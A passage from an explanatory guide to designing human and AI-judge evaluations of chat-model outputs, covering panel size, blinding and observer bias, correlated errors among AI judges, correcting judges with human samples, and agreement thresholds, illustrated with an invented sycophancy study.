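Both studies treat ratings of different items as independent, as if a new group of people labelled each one. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, the follow-up discussed earlier, drops this assumption. It could do so because all 123 scorers in the DICES dataset rated all 350 conversations. In one analysis, the researchers drew K people and used their ratings of every sampled conversation. In another, they drew K ratings separately for each conversation, without tracking who gave them.

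With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for majority-vote accuracy was 0.045 when the same people rated every conversation and 0.019 when the analysis ignored who they were. The rise in the best K from 40 to 100, the largest number tested, occurred for mean absolute error and for one measure of distance between distributions. The best K did not change for the other five metrics that reached significance in both cases.

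In the data on toxic comments, the same few people rated each batch of 20 comments. Accounting for these batches raised the smallest sufficient budget for accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500, while the best K stayed at one. For mean absolute error, the budget rose from 500 to 1,000. The earlier rise in the best K from 9 to 20 was also for mean absolute error, but each of these comments had only five real ratings, so a simulation with K = 20 repeats the same five opinions. Such resampling is a poor substitute for more people, according to the paper itself.

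The variance formula helps explain why it matters whether the same people score every output. If the same K people rate everything, the total number of scorers, R, equals K, and a larger K reduces the b²/R term. If each output gets new people, R is N × K, and that term is tiny even when K is small. Five ratings for each of 100 outputs could come from five people or from 500. Papers that report only the number of ratings per output omit the total number of scorers, which matters more for a claim about scorers in general.

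The best values of K should be treated as rough estimates. For majority-vote accuracy on DICES, Pandita and colleagues found that one rating per item was best, while the follow-up found that 40 were best, even when it ignored who gave the ratings. The follow-up resampled real answers instead of simulating them from a fitted distribution, and it distorted model B's answers differently. Either difference could have changed the best K.

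#### A large pool in practice

Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, had the kind of pool that the simulations assume. More than 1,900 people compared pairs of recordings from seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages, without knowing which system had produced which recording. Each person judged 150 randomly chosen sentences. The researchers checked how few people they could sample and still get a ranking that had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full one. They needed about 100 people to compare seven systems and about 200 to compare five.

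Ranking fewer systems took more people partly because the correlation threshold is stricter for short rankings. Swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.96 in a ranking of seven and to 0.90 in a ranking of five. The pool was also divided among ten languages, so 200 people means roughly 20 per language. These numbers are for reproducing a ranking that includes near-ties, and a study of one large difference would need far fewer people.

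### Dividing the work of a small panel

Recommendations for 25 or 100 ratings per item are meant for estimating the full range of opinion about each item, which a panel of three cannot do. Three scorers are too few to estimate what share of users would find a reply flattering, however many replies they read. The recommendations do not apply when the researcher wants the difference between two average scores, because that does not require a precise rating of any single reply.

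To estimate that difference, the panel can split up the prompts, as long as the same person scores both versions' replies to each prompt. In the invented study, three people who each take 100 different prompts would cover 300 prompts with the same 600 scores. The standard error would fall from 0.076 to 0.058 if the claim covers only these three people, but only from 0.138 to 0.129 if it covers scorers in general, because the panel still has only three people.

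If the scorers divide all the prompts, nobody can calculate agreement or notice that one scorer has misunderstood the rubric. A partial overlap solves this with little loss of precision. All three people could score the same 30 prompts and then divide another 210. The total is still 600 scores, and the standard error for scorers in general is 0.132. The shared prompts provide 60 replies, which is enough to calculate a rough agreement coefficient and examine the replies that caused disagreement.

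Additional prompts are worth buying up to a point. In the crossed version of the invented study with three scorers, scorer-by-condition variation accounts for more than half of the variance when there are more than 43 prompts. Beyond 156 prompts, adding a fourth scorer strengthens a general claim more than adding any number of prompts. If no fourth scorer is available, more prompts still strengthen the narrower claim about the existing panel.

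Another option is to choose prompts that bring out differences between models. In a small pilot with 15 systems, Anand kept the test items on which the systems' scores differed most, and the variance between systems rose from 0.003 to 0.70. In the main study, however, the selected items separated the systems no better than the best public benchmark did. Selecting prompts this way also changes what the study measures. Prompts chosen because they provoke flattery can show which version flatters more under pressure, but they will probably overstate how much the versions differ in ordinary use.

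## What does blinding prevent, and how can it fail?

Blinding prevents scorers' expectations from biasing their scores. Adding scorers or prompts would not remove this bias if all the scorers expect the same result. If scorers know that a reply came from the updated model and have heard that users complained about flattery, they have a reason to look for flattery in it. They will probably still score the clear cases correctly, but a reply between a 2 and a 3 is more likely to get the 3.

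### Why agreement does not reveal the bias

Suppose the two versions in the invented study are equally sycophantic, but all three scorers know which is which and expect the updated one to be worse. They all add one point to their scores for the same 30 of its 100 replies. The study then finds an effect of 0.3 points when the true effect is zero. Percent agreement does not change, because the scorers still differ by the same amount on each reply. If the 30 replies were otherwise typical, the consistency ICC would rise from 0.57 to about 0.61, because the added points make the scores vary more between replies.

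Treating the scorers as a random sample does not help either, because all three overstate the effect by the same amount. If only Scorer 1 had expected more flattery, the effect estimated from Scorer 1's scores would have differed from the other two estimates, and the researcher could have noticed.

### Evidence from medicine

The best measurements of this bias come from clinical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, the paper calculated an odds ratio (the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group) for each set of assessors. On average, the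 unblinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96. If blinded assessors found that a treatment halved the odds of failure, unblinded assessors would typically find that it cut them by about two-thirds.

Blinded and unblinded assessors still agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial. Reclassifying two or three patients, about 3% of the total, would have removed the bias. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among treated patients and 18% fewer among controls.

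Another 16 trials, with 2,854 patients, used rating scales, which are closer to a sycophancy rubric. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the effects in those trials by 0.23 standard deviations, according to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*. In the invented study, where single scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2, an exaggeration of that size would be nearly 0.3 points, compared with an estimated effect of 0.4. Good agreement does not prevent this bias, since the trial where it was largest used a scale with a reported ICC of 0.87.

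A larger study found no such bias. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared blinded and unblinded trials on the same medical question. In 46 meta-analyses of subjective outcomes, the ratio of unblinded to blinded odds ratios averaged 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. But trials that blind their assessors may differ from other trials in many ways, and the researchers counted trials with unclear blinding as unblinded, which could have hidden part of a real difference. They still recommend blinding.

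Comparisons within a trial are more convincing than comparisons between trials because blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, rates the evidence from within-trial comparisons as moderately certain and the evidence from between-trial comparisons as less certain. However, the bias varied so much among the 21 trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the average bias to correct other results.

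How far these figures apply to scoring text depends partly on who the scorers are. Crowd workers have no stake in a chat model, but researchers who score outputs for their own study may hope for a particular result, much as a doctor may after spending years on a treatment.

How much unblinded scoring distorts a result also depends on the kind of score. A few patients could change an odds ratio because failures were uncommon, and a few replies can do the same when a model behaviour is rare. Suppose blind scorers would flag 10 of 100 replies from each version. If knowing the condition leads scorers to flag six more from the updated version (3% of all 200 replies), the odds ratio rises from 1 to 1.7. Raising six replies by one point on a five-point scale would change the difference in means by only 0.06.

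### Telling scorers who wrote the text

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested how labels affect judgements of writing. They used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. In the human part of the experiment, 556 people chose which of two passages better matched a given style.

| Labels shown | Share choosing GPT-4's passage |
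|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

Haverals and Martin report the bias as the 13.7-point gap between swapped and correct labels. But scorers in a study that failed to blind them would see correct labels, so the 7.5-point gap between correct labels and no labels is more relevant. Showing correct labels turned a small preference for GPT-4 into no clear preference. Among AI judges, the gap between swapped and correct labels was larger, at 34.3 points.

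Labels do not always have a measurable effect. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers rated short stories 4.72 on average with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the study had roughly 250 readers, so it could easily have missed a bias as large as the one in the medical trials.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, varied the name of the model instead. In their study, 162 people each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models after reading a page that described it correctly, or as a stronger or weaker model from the same family. Before using it, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. The gap was smaller after three tasks but still present, although the description had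 no significant effect on the quality of their work. These participants gave general impressions of a model they had used. A model's reputation might influence scores less when scorers apply a precise rubric to single replies.

### What to hide, and how

| Information | How to hide it |
|---|---|
| Model | Remove names, give replies the same layout and label them with random codes |
| Condition | Mix replies from all conditions, and have someone who does no scoring keep the key |
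| Hypothesis | Recruit scorers from outside the team, and ask about several qualities instead of only the one of interest |
| Other scorers' scores | Give each scorer a separate form, and allow no discussion until all first scores are in |
| Order of collection | Shuffle the replies separately for each scorer, and remove dates and batch numbers |

*A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses several of these methods with AI judges, including a separate random order for each judge. Order matters because scorers may become stricter or more tired as they work. If they read all the old model's replies first, that change would look like a difference between the models.

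Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare answers from two unnamed models and see the models' names after each vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. Each vote is blind when it is cast, but regular visitors could learn to recognise a model's style. A small panel should therefore receive no feedback until it has finished scoring.

People who prepare the data should be blind too. Morabito et al. decided which participants to remove without knowing which description each one had seen. Hróbjartsson et al. blanked out the results in trial reports before colleagues judged how subjective each outcome was.

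### When the text reveals its source

Hiding who wrote an answer helps little if scorers can tell from the writing. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators compared answers from ChatGPT and physicians to questions about medication. The evaluators were not told who had written each answer, but all three could reliably tell, which the paper calls "de facto unblinding". They had also co-written the paper, so they knew the study's purpose. The paper suggests that length and style may have revealed the source of the answers, though it did not test which features mattered.

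Two versions of one model should be harder to tell apart, but headings, favourite phrases and the standard wording of a refusal can still identify them. *InterPol* (2026) warns that anonymous model comparisons can fail in this way, and that people could exploit this to manipulate rankings. Scorers may also guess wrongly. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some readers thought comments labelled as human seemed too polished and suspected that AI had helped with them. Others took typos in comments labelled as AI for signs of a human author.

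Sometimes a reply reveals its source. In *MedBot vs RealDoc*, four answers from the medical model BioMistral included a statement that an AI had written them, and the researchers excluded those answers to keep the study blind. Excluding such replies can bias a comparison if they come from one model more often than another, or if they are mainly of certain kinds. Deleting only the revealing sentence keeps the rest of the reply in the study.

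Formatting is harder to deal with because it may be part of the behaviour under study. Converting replies to plain text removes headings and bold type with little harm, but rewriting the replies in a uniform style could also remove the flattery.

Some interventions are impossible to hide. If a new system prompt makes the model open every reply with a warning, scorers will see which replies have one. Hróbjartsson and colleagues left out trials with a similar problem, such as those in which an X-ray showed the ceramic material used in the experimental treatment. Hiding the hypothesis is especially important when scorers can tell the groups apart, because they have less reason to favour one group if they do not know what the researchers expect. Adding replies from other models also makes it harder for scorers to work out which groups the researchers are comparing.

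Even perfect blinding would not remove a scorer's preference for a particular style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked medical answers with names hidden, and they favoured their own models' answers by an average of 1.24 places. Showing the names reduced this preference by 0.09 places. The judges were apparently responding to something in the answers themselves. Similarly, a person who likes bullet points could favour one model without wondering who wrote the answers.

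### Asking scorers to guess

Researchers can test blinding by asking scorers to guess the condition of each reply and comparing their success with chance. Clinical trials often use the Bang blinding index, which *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network*, a chiropractic trial, applied to its patients. When scorers must choose between two conditions, the index for each condition is

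index = 2 × share of correct guesses − 1

The blinding index is 1 if every guess is right, 0 if half are right and −1 if all are wrong. Researchers generally treat values up to 0.30 as successful blinding. That threshold is lenient for a study of model outputs, because an index of 0.30 means that 65% of guesses were right. With 100 replies, someone guessing at random would get 65 or more right less than once in 500 attempts.

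The index needs a separate value for each condition because scorers may guess one version more often than the other. A scorer who guesses "updated" for 80% of the replies from both versions gets 0.6 for the updated version and −0.6 for the old one. Someone who saw only the first value might conclude that blinding had failed, even though this scorer cannot tell the versions apart.

The main objection to guess tests is that correct guesses may reflect a real effect. If the updated model is more sycophantic, scorers who have heard about the complaints can use the flattery as a clue. In the invented study, a scorer who guessed "updated" for every reply with an above-average score would be right about 57% of the time if the true effect were 0.4. A success rate of 57% would therefore not be evidence of a leak, but 80% would suggest that the scorer had other clues.

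*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems, half of them by ChatGPT, and said after each rating whether they thought a human or an AI had written the poem. People tended to attribute the poems they liked to humans. Their opinion of a poem may have influenced their guess, but it is also possible that their guess influenced their rating, because the consent page had told them that the study was about perceptions of authorship.

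Comparing the effect between correctly and incorrectly guessed replies does not solve the problem. If high scores lead scorers to guess "updated", the correctly guessed replies will include many high-scoring ones from the updated model and many low-scoring ones from the old model, so the effect will look larger among them even if the scoring was fair. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably correct for bias from failed blinding.

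Asking scorers to guess the source of each reply, and to give their reasons, is more useful after all the scoring is finished. A scorer who mentions headings has spotted a clue that blinding should have removed, while one who mentions only flattery may have noticed the effect being measured. The researcher can also give a second group of scorers the same replies with the correct labels. If both groups find about the same effect, recognising the source probably did little to bias the scores. The second group needs to score enough replies, since Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn that comparisons on a small subset have too little statistical power.

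### Reporting who scored and how

Papers often say that assessors were blind without explaining how. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* examined 52 trials, including 18 that relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported blinding, but five did not describe the method.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. Three of its 28 criteria concern human scorers:

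| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers | Qualifications and affiliations | Number of scorers and how the researchers recruited them |
| Process | Content of the instructions, and whether scoring was blind | Number of independent scorers per item and how the researchers resolved disagreements |
| Agreement | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic, or an explanation of why none is suitable and a description of the disagreements |

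Asking for both the number of scorers and the number per item is helpful because it lets readers distinguish R from K.

The standard includes a sample passage in which three scorers, blind to whether a person or a model wrote each answer, grade every question and discuss their disagreements. McCaslin and colleagues invented the passage to demonstrate good reporting, so its figures are not evidence about how well three scorers agree.

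STREAM covers only how fully a report describes a test, so a developer can meet the minimum for the scoring process by describing the instructions and stating that scoring was not blind. The three criteria also don't require a report to say whether scorers knew the hypothesis or could guess the source, which readers need to know to judge whether the blinding worked.

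## Can AI judges stand in for extra scorers?

AI judges can cheaply score outputs that nobody has time to read, but they are poor substitutes for extra human scorers because they tend to repeat the same errors. Five runs of one judge give little more information than one run, and judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. AI judges are most useful when a few people also score a random sample of the outputs, so that the researcher can use the human scores to correct the judge's results.

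### Running one judge several times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a judge may give the same reply a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran each of three open-weight models three times on the same judging tasks, with identical instructions. One task was to decide whether a summary was consistent with its source article. Krippendorff's alpha between a model's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3. When the models compared two chatbot conversations, alpha was between 0.27 and 0.56. Even Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict every time in only 61% of cases.

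Newer judges can be far more consistent, at least on narrow questions. In *SWE Atlas*, a test of coding agents, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 check 30 answers about computer code five times, making 510 yes-or-no judgements in each run. All five runs gave the same verdict for 99.2% of the judgements, and the mean kappa between runs was 0.98. Three models from different companies agreed less with each other when they applied the benchmark's criteria to the same responses, with a kappa between 0.74 and 0.84 for each pair.

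Averaging repeated runs of an AI judge reduces only its random error. Suppose a judge has an error variance of 0.6, like one scorer in the invented study, and 0.1 of this is random variation between runs. The other 0.5 comes from errors on particular replies that stay the same from run to run. For example, a judge that scores a warm reply as flattery will probably do so in every run. Averaging five runs reduces the random part to 0.02, so the total is still 0.52. Averaging five people with independent errors would reduce the total to 0.12.

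*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge had to be run 11 times on average for its majority vote to have a 95% chance of matching its verdict from 50 runs. But even the verdict from 50 runs may be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges and found two that were highly consistent between runs (reliability above 0.95) but had a severe position bias, meaning that the order of two answers affected which one they preferred.

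Running an inconsistent judge a few times can still help a little. A majority vote over three runs raised the accuracy of Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges on the summaries by 1 to 3 percentage points. Turning off random word choice made each judge's scores repeatable but slightly less accurate than those from a typical single run with it on.

### How many scorers is a panel of judges worth?

Combining different judges into a panel should work better than repeating one judge, provided that their errors differ. The *effective number of scorers* measures the panel's gain as the number of scorers with independent errors whose average would be as accurate as the panel's.

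If each of k judges has an error variance of E, and the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of c, the error variance of their average is

(E/k) × (1 + (k − 1) × c)

The average of n independent scorers would have an error variance of E/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

The effective number of judges is k when the errors of k judges are uncorrelated, and 1 when their errors are perfectly correlated. For a correlation c between 0 and 1, the effective number never exceeds 1/c, however many judges are added.

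The formula also applies to repeated runs of the same judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) estimated the correlation between a judge's errors in different runs on deliberately difficult comparisons. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, so five runs would be worth between 1.0 and 1.4 independent ones.

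#### Nine judges from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each judge decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label given by 100 people for that pair. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent ones.

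The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli simulated nine judges that made the same kinds of error independently, allowing for some pairs being harder than others. Their majority was right about 94% of the time. In the real data, all nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

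Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks:

| Task | Effective number of nine judges | Effective number of ten human labels | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 5.79 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 4.78 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible of two explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 4.03 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
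| Better of two replies (RewardBench) | 1.99 | – | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four tasks, but a researcher can identify the best judge only by checking all of them against known answers or human scores. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average error correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The highest correlation for any pair was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

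Kohli simulated the ten-person panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from those given by the 100 people, and treating them as the work of ten interchangeable scorers. For the first task, the effective number of scorers, 5.79, implies an error correlation of about 0.08. This method probably makes the human scorers look better than they are, because drawing new labels for each item hides any correlation between particular people who share a habit, and because the "right" answers came from the same 100 people. Still, the gap between 0.08 and 0.39 is large.

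Kohli's judges are no longer the newest, but later studies found similar patterns. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) used AI judges to compare AI systems and checked the judges' choices against people's votes on the same pairs of answers. When the judges disagreed with people, they tended to do so on the same pairs, and a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

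#### Correlated scores and correlated errors

AI judges' scores should be correlated, because the judges are meant to measure the same real differences between replies. Two perfect judges would give identical scores. Only correlated errors reduce the effective number of judges, and a researcher can detect them only by comparing the judges' scores with an outside standard, such as human scores or known answers.

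Correlated errors can make a panel of AI judges look much more reliable than it is. Suppose each of nine judges has the variances from the invented study, 0.8 for real differences and 0.6 for errors, and their errors correlate at 0.39. The scores of any two judges would then correlate at (0.8 + 0.39 × 0.6)/1.4 = 0.74, and the Spearman-Brown formula would give the panel's average a reliability of 0.96. But averaging the nine judges would reduce error only as much as averaging 2.18 independent ones, so real differences would make up only 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6/2.18) = 74% of the average's variance. For three people with the same variances and independent errors, the share would be 80%.

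In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six AI judges scored the same 150 items. Each group's average score was highly reliable, but agreement between the two averages was lower. That agreement was best on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on a scale from 0 to 10.

#### Do judges share errors when they use a rubric?

Kohli tested language inference and preferences between replies, not rubric scoring of behaviour. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied rubric scoring with more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. On all seven sets of outputs with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human scores. For essays by English learners, the mean quadratic kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people.

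One of the judges, Jev, is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each permitted score without writing any text. Despite this difference, the language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the roughly half expected if the errors had been independent.

Some of these errors may only be differences in scoring conventions, because the people followed each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges were given rubrics that Rao and Callison-Burch wrote. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all the language models gave lower scores on average than people did. If the judges were equally strict with both versions of a chat model, the strictness would cancel out of a comparison, as leniency in people does, but a shared bias against one version's style would not.

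### What does the rubric contribute?

A clear standard can make judges nearly interchangeable. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort. These six combinations of model and effort level then marked all the answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in marks, and differences in the judges' leniency explained 0.2%.

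Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions and had the judges mark the same answers again.

| What the judges received | Agreement ICC for one judge |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 |
| Official answer, without criteria or descriptions of each level | 0.888 |
| No rubric and no official answer | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference, but when Lin also removed the official answer, reliability fell from 0.89 to 0.63 and marks rose by about 7% of the maximum.

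This is encouraging for factual checks, but a sycophancy rubric has criteria and no official answer. Lin did not test judges with criteria alone on the questions that have an official answer. Three of the twelve questions were writing tasks with no official answer, and the judges gave all six writers nearly the same marks on these, even with detailed criteria. No person marked the answers, so it is unclear whether the writing was equally good or the judges missed differences.

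Lin concludes that one judge is enough. Average reliability was 0.92, which supports this conclusion because it leaves little for averaging to improve. Lin's argument rests partly on reliability being the same whether the panel had two judges or six, but that doesn't support the conclusion, because the coefficient describes a single judge and would stay about the same however much averaging helped.

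Both arguments rely on agreement between only two models, which may share mistakes. To check the judges, Lin had them mark blank answer sheets, which always got zero, and the official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks. The judges can therefore recognise the extremes, but they could still make the same mistakes about partly correct answers.

### Checking judges against experts

The most direct test is to compare an AI judge's scores with experts' scores for the same outputs. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They used four sets of outputs: school essays, chatbots' replies to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. They tested five models as judges and five ways of instructing them. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert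 score, as a share of the scale, for two of those methods.

| Outputs | Original rubric in one prompt | Rubric first rewritten by an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Biology answers | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| DNA orders | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Putting the original rubric in a single prompt generally worked best. The rewritten rubrics were meant to be clearer and more detailed, but the one for harmful requests made the judge far less accurate. Without the expert scores, the researchers might have assumed the more detailed rubric was better.

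Three administrative assistants also scored some of the essays, and three research assistants scored the biology answers. In the report's most conservative analysis, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers. Only the difference on the essays was statistically significant. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much.

Dev and colleagues describe this comparison with people as small and preliminary, and newer judges may be more accurate. The results suggest that a tested judge could replace a non-expert when the aim is to approximate expert scores. However, a judge with a small average error can still bias a comparison between models. It could score one model slightly too high and another slightly too low, and have the same average error as a judge whose mistakes favour neither.

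### Correcting a judge with a few human scores

Researchers often have people score a sample of outputs, report how well the judge agrees with them, and then base their results on the judge's scores alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that this wastes the human scores, which could also improve the estimate. To correct a comparison between two versions of a model, the researcher can proceed as follows:

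1. The judge scores both versions' replies to every prompt, and the researcher calculates the average difference.
2. The researcher picks a random sample of the prompts. People score both replies to each one without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which version wrote which reply.
3. For each sampled prompt, the researcher subtracts the human difference from the judge's difference. The average of the results is an estimate of the judge's bias.
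4. The researcher subtracts this bias from the judge's average difference over all the prompts.

Suppose the judge's scores give a difference of 0.60 points over 1,000 prompts. On a random 100 of those prompts, the judge's scores give 0.58 and human scores give 0.38. The judge's estimated bias is 0.20, and subtracting that from 0.60 gives a corrected effect of 0.40.

This method is a form of *prediction-powered inference*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that for yes-or-no scores, the method gives an unbiased estimate with a human sample of any size. The sample must be random. If people score only the replies that the judge rated most sycophantic, the judge's bias on those replies might differ from its bias on the rest.

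The researcher also has to correct for the judge's bias in each condition separately, because it may differ between them. Suppose the judge scores the updated model 0.3 points too high and the old one 0.1 points too high. Subtracting the average bias of 0.2 from both scores would leave the estimated effect 0.2 points too large.

#### How many outputs do people need to score?

Kim starts from the number of human-scored outputs that a study would need without a judge, n\*. If a judge scores N outputs, people need to score only n of them. Rearranged, Kim's formula is

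1/n\* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n

R² is the squared correlation between the human scores and the scores predicted from the judge's scores. In Kim's example, a study would need 200 human-scored outputs without a judge, but only 65 with 2,000 judge scores and an R² of 0.70. Collecting more judge scores would hardly help, because the study would still need at least 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60 human-scored outputs.

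| R² | Human-scored outputs needed with 2,000 judge scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 145 |
| 0.5 | 106 |
| 0.7 | 65 |
| 0.9 | 22 |

Even a mediocre judge can therefore save some work. But R² has to be estimated from a pilot, so Kim suggests planning with a cautiously low value.

A large reduction in human labels also requires a capable judge. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

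Kim also considers having people score more outputs of the kinds the judge predicts poorly. This reduced the number of human scores by up to 13% when R² was 0.8 for one kind of output and 0.1 for another, but by only about 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

Errors in the human scores also limit R². In the invented study, real variation between prompts contributes 0.36 to the variance of the differences one scorer finds between the two versions, and residual error contributes 0.64. Even a judge that measured the real variation perfectly would reach an R² of only 0.36 against that scorer, or 0.63 against the average of three scorers.

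*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that, with very few human scores, the correction sometimes performs worse than the human scores alone. The paper's software therefore requires at least 15 human-scored items before it reports statistics based on a judge. The paper also describes a refined method that gives the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how useful they are. With large enough samples, this method is never less powerful than using the human scores alone.

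#### More outputs, but the same few scorers

Kim treats human scores as the standard and considers only one human scorer. This makes sense when disagreement between people is noise, but less so when a reply has several defensible scores. The correction makes the judge's estimate match what the people in the study would have found, including their leanings. If Scorer 1 is the only human scorer and reads exclamation marks as fawning, the corrected effect will reflect that reading for all 1,000 prompts.

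An AI judge therefore helps much more with a claim about the existing panel than with a claim about scorers in general. Suppose the three scorers in the invented study still read 100 prompts, and a judge scores those and another 900. At best, the standard error would fall from 0.076 to 0.050 for a claim about only these three people, but only from 0.138 to 0.126 for a claim about scorers in general. Adding three more people instead of the judge would reduce the standard error for the general claim to 0.106.

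## How much agreement is needed before an effect can be trusted?

No agreement coefficient, high or low, can prove whether an effect is real. Whether the scorers' errors differ between conditions matters more, and the coefficient doesn't measure that. Researchers still often treat the coefficient as a pass mark for the whole study.

### The usual cut-offs

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, proposed the best-known labels for kappa. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and introduced them to discuss a single example, the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis. Krippendorff set stricter limits for alpha. In a passage quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*, he says researchers customarily require 0.800, and 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit for tentative conclusions.

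Two other sets of labels are common for the intraclass correlation (ICC). Cicchetti published one in 1994, and the test publisher Pearson (2017) uses it to interpret agreement ICCs. Koo and Li proposed the other in 2016 and advised researchers to apply it to the whole 95% confidence interval, not just the estimate.

| Source | Coefficient | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Below 0 poor, 0–0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect |
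| Krippendorff | Alpha | 0.800 customary, 0.667 the minimum for tentative conclusions |
| Cicchetti | ICC | Below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, 0.75 and above excellent |
| Koo and Li | ICC | Below 0.50 poor, 0.50–0.75 moderate, 0.75–0.90 good, above 0.90 excellent |

A coefficient of 0.65 is therefore "substantial", "good", "moderate" or too low even for tentative conclusions, depending on which cut-offs a paper cites.

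*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) reports that Krippendorff chose 0.8 because he had observed that correlations between two variables tended not to be significant when people had coded both with a reliability below 0.8. If both variables have a reliability of 0.8, random errors shrink their correlation to 0.8 times its true size. But a comparison between two versions of a model has only one error-prone variable, the score, because the researcher knows which version wrote each reply. With a reliability of 0.8, the standardised effect therefore shrinks only to √0.8 ≈ 0.89 times its true size. A reliability of 0.64 would shrink it to 0.8 times, and the average of three scorers reaches 0.64 when single-scorer reliability is just 0.37.

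### Arguments for a fixed minimum

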